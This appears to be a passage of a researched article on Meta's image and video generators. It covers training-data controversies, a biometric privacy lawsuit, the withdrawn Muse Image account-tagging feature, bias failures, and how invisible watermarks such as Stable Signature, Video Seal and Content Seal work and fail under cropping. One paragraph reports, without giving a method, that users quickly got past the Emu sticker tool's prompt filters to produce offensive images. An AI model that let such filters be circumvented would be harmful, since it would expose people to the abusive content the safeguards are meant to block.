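WebVid's source later became obvious when ModelScope, another model trained on it, often generated videos with a recognizable Shutterstock logo. Singer and colleagues had removed captioned images that probably had watermarks, but they describe no such step for the videos. In January 2023 Shutterstock announced that Meta would use its licensed collections to train AI, and Emu Video was trained on licensed clips that year. WebVid's creators stopped distributing the dataset in early 2024 after a legal demand from Shutterstock.

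Make-A-Video's captioned images came from LAION-5B, a list of links to pictures across the web, with their captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Meta had used less than half of the list and had filtered out sexual images, so it is unknown whether any of this material reached Make-A-Video. Automatic filters can miss such material, and the collection is too large for anyone to check by hand.

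Outsiders can no longer get WebVid or the original LAION-5B from their creators, so they could not properly reproduce the training even with Meta's code.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Reuters in September 2023 that the company had trained its new AI assistant on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but had excluded private messages and posts shared only with friends and family. Meta said it had used the public posts to train Emu, the assistant's image generator. Someone who posted a holiday photo publicly in 2015 had chosen to let strangers see it, but could hardly have foreseen that it might be used to train an image generator.

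Residents of Illinois and California filed a proposed class action against Meta on September 4, 2026, according to a press release from their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026). They allege that Meta trained Emu and Muse Image on users' pictures and in doing so extracted and stored biometric data about their faces without the written consent that Illinois law requires. The suit also covers pictures that people submit in prompts to Meta's generators, and a face-recognition system for the company's smart glasses. The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Meta called the suit "without merit" and said it had been transparent about how it uses people's information.

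Meta lists public posts among the training sources for Muse Image, so their use isn't really in dispute. It is harder for the plaintiffs to show that training an image generator on a face amounts to collecting biometric data, and they may also struggle to prove that the model trained on their own photos. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* describes Meta's request to dismiss a proposed class action in Illinois, either this one or a similar one. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their photos, and that it is exempt from the state's biometric law because it has a financial services subsidiary. Meta's secrecy about its training data helps the first argument, because users have no list in which to look for their own pictures.

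### Failures in the Emu products

Users soon got past the prompt filters on Emu's hosted products. In autumn 2023 Meta added a tool to Messenger that turned short descriptions into stickers. Meta had announced safeguards for the tool, but within days ordinary users were getting past them without any technical skill and posting stickers of child soldiers, the Nintendo character Waluigi with a rifle, and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, with bare buttocks. Most of these pictures were crude jokes that would fool nobody. Meta referred reporters to an earlier post warning that its models could return inaccurate or inappropriate results, and said it would improve the features as people gave feedback.

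Meta's image generator also failed on harmless requests. In April 2024, Mia Sato of The Verge asked it dozens of times for an Asian man with a white friend or a white wife, and it nearly always drew two Asian people. CNN then had similar trouble with other mixed-race couples. Meta pointed CNN to a post about its efforts to reduce bias. These informal tests don't give a reliable failure rate, but two newsrooms found the same problem independently. Singer and colleagues had warned about this kind of bias in 2022. Emu's evaluators had judged how well its images matched their prompts, but an average over thousands of varied prompts can hide a consistent failure on a few.

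### Muse Image and other people's Instagram accounts

The largest dispute came with the launch of Muse Image on July 7, 2026. Meta AI users could type @ and the name of a public Instagram account, and the model would use that account's photos as a reference for a new picture. TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026) explained that this let users make pictures with someone else's likeness by tagging them. Meta had turned the feature on for all public accounts, and anyone who objected had to opt out in their settings.

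Objections came quickly. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged people on Instagram to turn the setting off. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the feature "should absolutely be opt-in", Baeza Garcia reported in *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (2026). On July 9, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and other users to opt out, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). The union called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. The talent agency CAA also objected. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) quoted the Australian member of parliament Allegra Spender as "really worried" that anyone could use people's photos in this way.

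Meta removed the feature on July 10, three days after launch. It said it had wanted to help people make pictures while letting account holders decide whether others could use their public posts as references, but acknowledged that the feature had "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision and said that a feature encouraging people to make non-consensual replicas was unwise.

Meta's explanation does not address the main complaint. An opt-out gives control only to people who know about it, and most account holders could not have known in the first days. Even an opt-in would have obtained consent only from the account holder, not from the friends, relatives and children who often appear in their photos.

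Some headlines overstated what Meta withdrew. *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) refers to the whole model, but Muse Image stayed available and still accepts uploaded photos, so someone can save a stranger's public picture and upload it. The withdrawal made this less convenient and stopped Meta from presenting other people's accounts as source material, but protection against misuse still depends on the filters. The withdrawal also did not change the use of public posts in training, which is separate from using a photo as a reference for one picture.

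Meta does not appear to have brought the feature back by early December 2026. Its dancing-video feature from November starts from the user's own avatar instead.

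## Watermarks and the detection of Meta's generated images and videos

Singer and colleagues put the visible watermark on every Make-A-Video clip because the model could produce realistic-looking footage and they wanted viewers to know it was generated. Anyone can read such a mark without special software, but cropping the picture tightly enough removes it.

Developers now also use C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks, neither of which viewers can see in the picture. C2PA metadata is attached to a file and describes its origin, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A digital signature lets software check whether anyone has altered this information. An invisible watermark encodes a string of bits in tiny changes to the pixels.

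| | Visible watermark | C2PA metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Any viewer | Software that supports the standard | Usually only a matching detector |
| After a screenshot | Survives if it is in the frame | Lost | Often survives |
| After a crop | Survives if the crop includes it | Depends on the editing program | Depends on the method and the size of the crop |
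| After compression on upload | Survives | Lost if the platform strips it | Usually survives |

Determined people can remove or forge watermarks. In *A Content-dependent Watermark for Safeguarding Image Attribution*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn that forged watermarks can damage AI developers' reputations by attributing images to the wrong source.

### Stable Signature

Researchers at Meta AI, the French institute Inria and Sorbonne University found a way to build an invisible watermark into latent diffusion models, a type that includes Emu. Their method, described in *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), changes only the decoder, which produces the final pixels.

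They first train two small networks together. One hides a random string of bits in a picture, and the other, the extractor, reads the string back. Between these steps, the training program randomly crops, compresses or otherwise alters the picture, so the networks learn a mark that survives such changes. The team then keeps only the extractor.

Next they choose one fixed string of 48 bits, the signature, and fine-tune the decoder until the extractor reads that signature in everything the decoder produces. The model compresses each training picture, and two decoders restore it: the original one and the one in training. The fine-tuning minimizes a sum of two losses:

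`L = L_message + λ × L_image`

The message loss compares the extracted bits with the signature. If a signature bit is 1 and the extractor gives 1 a probability of 0.9, the loss for that bit is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the probability is only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The image loss measures how different the two restored pictures would look to a person. Without it, the decoder could spoil the picture to make the bits easier to read. The weight λ, normally 2, balances the two losses. The decoder learned to put its changes in textured areas, where people don't notice them, and to leave plain backgrounds alone. Fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 pictures and takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

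This approach suits a model whose weights are public. If a developer adds the watermark in a separate step after generation, people who run the downloaded model can skip that step. With Stable Signature, the mark comes from the weights, so every copy of the model produces marked pictures unless someone retrains it. This advantage has mattered little for Meta's own main generators, because their weights are private. A developer can also give each customer a copy with a different signature to trace pictures back to that customer.

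### The detection test

To check a picture, a program counts how many of the k extracted bits match the signature, and flags the picture if at least τ of them do. Requiring all 48 to match would miss many edited pictures, while a low threshold would flag ordinary photographs. If each bit of an unmarked picture matches at random, like a coin toss, the probability of a false alarm is:

`FPR(τ) = Σ C(k, i) / 2^k, summed from i = τ to k`

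C(k, i) is the number of ways exactly i of the k bits can match. About 87.8 million of the roughly 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings match a given signature in at least 41 places, so the false-positive rate for τ = 41 is about 3 in 10 million. At τ = 40 it would be about 17 in 10 million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate under one in a million.

The calculation depends on the coin-toss assumption, which did not hold at first because the extractor's raw bits on ordinary pictures favored particular values and depended on one another. Fernandez and colleagues added a correction that removes both effects and checked the result experimentally. If the bits from some type of photograph still tended to match the signature, the true false-positive rate for those photographs would be higher than the formula predicts.

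At this false-positive rate, a company that checked a billion unmarked uploads a day would wrongly flag about 310 of them, and each error could put an AI label on a real photograph. Detection without a watermark is far worse. The best such method known to the team found half of generated images at a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100, which would mean about 10 million false alarms a day at the same volume.

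A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more edited pictures. At a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, Stable Signature detected 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of the image, and 65% of those that were cropped, changed in brightness and compressed as JPEGs. Tracing pictures to customers requires a higher threshold, 44 matching bits instead of 41 for 1,000 customers, because each extra signature is another chance for an accidental match.

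### Marking after generation

Stable Signature requires a decoder that the developer can fine-tune. A separate watermarking network can instead mark any finished picture or video, including one shot on a phone. FAIR published such a system for video, *Video Seal*, in December 2024 (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024). Its network takes a frame reduced to 256 × 256 pixels and produces a faint pattern that encodes 96 bits. The program then enlarges the pattern and adds it to the full-size frame. To save computation, it generates a pattern for only one frame in four and reuses it for the next three. The extractor reads each frame separately and averages the results to decide each bit.

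Video compression is a particular difficulty because it discards small details to save space, and a watermark is made of small details. Video Seal recovered 99% of the bits from unedited videos, 85% after compression and 73% after combinations of edits, such as compression followed by a crop and a brightness change. Random guessing would give 50%, and the five image watermarking methods it was compared with recovered 49% to 61% after the combined edits. By the formula above, a 96-bit mark needs 72 matching bits to keep false alarms under one in a million. An accuracy of 73% is about 70 bits, so a video with the average result for combined edits would fall just short of that threshold. But the average covers edits of different strengths, and many videos would have more matching bits.

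FAIR released Video Seal's code and trained model. Meta also offers a larger collection of watermarking tools called Meta Seal, which covers images, video, audio and text and includes Stable Signature. One tool marks pictures from autoregressive generators, a type that includes Make-A-Scene. Another, Sync Seal, helps reverse geometric changes to an image. Meta released the collection's weights under the permissive MIT license, so it has been much more open about watermarking than about its image generators.

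In November 2025 Meta's engineers described how they had deployed invisible video watermarks at large scale on the company's platforms. The watermarks can help detect AI-generated videos, find who posted a video first and identify the camera or tool used to make it. Much of the work concerned cost. Meta's available GPUs ran the watermarking network quickly but had no hardware for encoding video, so frames had to be sent back to CPUs for encoding. The engineers moved the whole job to CPUs. This was less than half as fast at first, but they tuned it until a single process came within 5% of the GPUs' speed.

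The watermark also made videos harder to compress. The first version raised the bitrate by about 20%, so viewers would have needed more bandwidth for the same quality. The engineers removed most of this increase by choosing more carefully which frames to mark. Some marks were visible even in videos that scored well on automatic quality measures, so the engineers had to rely on people to inspect the results. In their account, they call Video Seal state of the art but do not identify it as the system in production, and they give no detection rate.

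### From Imagine to Content Seal

Meta's image products have had invisible watermarks since the Emu period. In December 2023, Meta announced one for Imagine, its free image-generation website. According to Bawaba AI, one deep-learning model would add the watermark and a matching model would read it. CoinGeek reported that Meta said the watermark would survive cropping, screenshots and changes to color or brightness. It is unclear from either description whether Imagine used Stable Signature. Meta also put a small visible logo in the corner of some generated pictures.

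Meta introduced an invisible watermark called Content Seal with Muse Image in July 2026. Meta said the signal "stays intact — even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted", and previewed a web page where people can upload a picture to check for it. In Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*, Meta said this version is proprietary, although it had released open-source versions of the technology before. The earlier releases suggest some relation to Meta's published research, but Meta has not identified the method Content Seal uses, and results for Stable Signature or Video Seal cannot replace tests of Content Seal itself.

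Engadget found that the detector recognized new Muse pictures, edited images and screenshots. It did not recognize pictures from Meta's older models. After a few uploads, it reported that the user had reached a daily limit. The new pictures carry no visible mark. Meta's assistant could not check images, so users had to know about the detector's separate page.

In its announcement, Meta promised Content Seal only for pictures made in the Meta AI app and on its website. Muse Image is also available in Instagram Stories, in WhatsApp and through a developer interface, but Meta did not make clear whether pictures made there carry the mark. Content Seal did not cover video at launch, though Meta planned to add video support soon, so it appears to be separate from the video watermark that Meta's engineers had described eight months earlier.

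### The Reuters cropping test

Three days after the launch, Reuters published a test of the detector in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026). It reported that the detector verified all 40 Muse Image pictures in their original form. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, the detector failed to verify 22 of the 40 (55%).

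Some outlets confused the share of cropped pictures that the tool identified with the share it missed. Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, wrote that the tool still identified 55% of them, but the correct figure is 45%, as reported in Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026).

With a sample of only forty pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, assuming the pictures were typical of Muse Image's output. Reuters also gave a single figure for all the crops, which doesn't show how quickly detection declines as a crop gets tighter. But even a failure rate of about 40% is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that the signal stays intact when someone crops a picture. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.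 That is a reasonable technical limit, but Meta had not mentioned it in the launch post, and people often cut a photograph in half to focus on one person.

Stable Signature shows that a watermark can survive much tighter crops. It detected about 90% of watermarked pictures cropped to a tenth of the original image, at a false-positive rate of one in a million. This result is not directly comparable with Content Seal's, because Content Seal may use a stricter threshold or make a fainter mark.

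Siwei Lyu, who studies image forensics at the State University of New York at Buffalo and had not evaluated Meta's tool, told Reuters that watermarks can work very well while they are intact, but that cropping, resizing or heavy compression may weaken them, depending on the design. Sarah Barrington of the University of California, Berkeley, compared watermarks to other security measures that are useful but imperfect, and said that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none. Content Seal reached that 90% level for the untouched pictures but fell far short of it for the cropped ones.

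As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced a fix, and there seem to have been no later public tests of cropping. According to a European Broadcasting Union guide to detection tools, journalists and researchers had tested Meta's detector less than Google's or OpenAI's.

### Why a missing mark proves little

Meta tells users of the detector that a picture with a negative result is unlikely to have been made or edited with the Meta AI app or website. The Reuters test undermines this claim for cropped pictures. If Reuters' 40 cropped pictures were mixed with 60 ordinary photographs, the detector would find no mark in 82 of the 100, and more than a quarter of those (22) would be from Muse Image.

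A negative result is weak evidence that a picture is real, because the picture could have come from one of Meta's older models, another company's generator, or a downloaded model that adds no mark. A positive result is much more informative, but Content Seal also marks pictures that people have only edited with Meta's tools, so a marked picture may show something that really happened.

The labels on Instagram and Facebook can also miss AI-generated content. Meta reads signals that other companies' tools leave in a file, and adds an "AI info" label to a post if they indicate that AI created the content. If AI only modified it, the information goes into a menu. Meta may also require users to label realistic video and audio themselves, but not images, and it acknowledges on its help page that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection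 is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that Instagram had wrongly labeled photos after users removed the background in Canva, a common design tool, while AI-generated pictures went unlabeled.

### Pressure for common standards

Four months before Content Seal appeared, Meta's Oversight Board asked the company to do more. The Board is a panel of outside experts that makes binding decisions on individual posts and issues broader recommendations. Its case concerned a fake video of destroyed buildings in Haifa, posted to Facebook during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. The post got more than 700,000 views, and Meta did not review it although six users had reported it. The Board concluded that Meta should have labeled the video "High Risk AI", according to *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, its summary of the March 10, 2026 decision.

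The Board recommended that Meta attach both C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools create, show the metadata to users, and invest in better detection. It was concerned by reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently even to its own AI content. Content Seal meets part of this recommendation. It would have helped with the Haifa video only if someone had made the video with Meta's tools and Meta had already extended Content Seal to video. To identify fakes made with other tools, Meta has to read other companies' marks or detect AI content that has none.

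Engadget noted that Content Seal is not compatible with C2PA or with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. In July 2026 The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* argued that Meta should have used SynthID instead, and said Content Seal sounded like "a less accessible and reliable version" of it. OpenAI uses both SynthID and C2PA. In October Google opened a separate website for checking content made with its own AI or its partners' tools. Kohli announced the site in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026).

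Users have good reason to want a shared system, because they rarely know which company's model made a suspicious picture. Researchers quoted by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, point out that separate systems force people to try one detector after another. Meta might reasonably hesitate to depend on a rival's watermark, and if every company used the same one, a single weakness would affect all their pictures. Neither concern explains why Meta's pictures lack C2PA metadata, which Meta could add alongside Content Seal.

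The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. The requirement generally applies from August 2, 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market by then until December 2, 2026. Muse Image launched in July, so the later date would apply to it if it was on the EU market by August 2. The law calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Content Seal is machine-readable, but the cropping failures raise doubts about its robustness, and it does not work with the systems that Google and OpenAI use.
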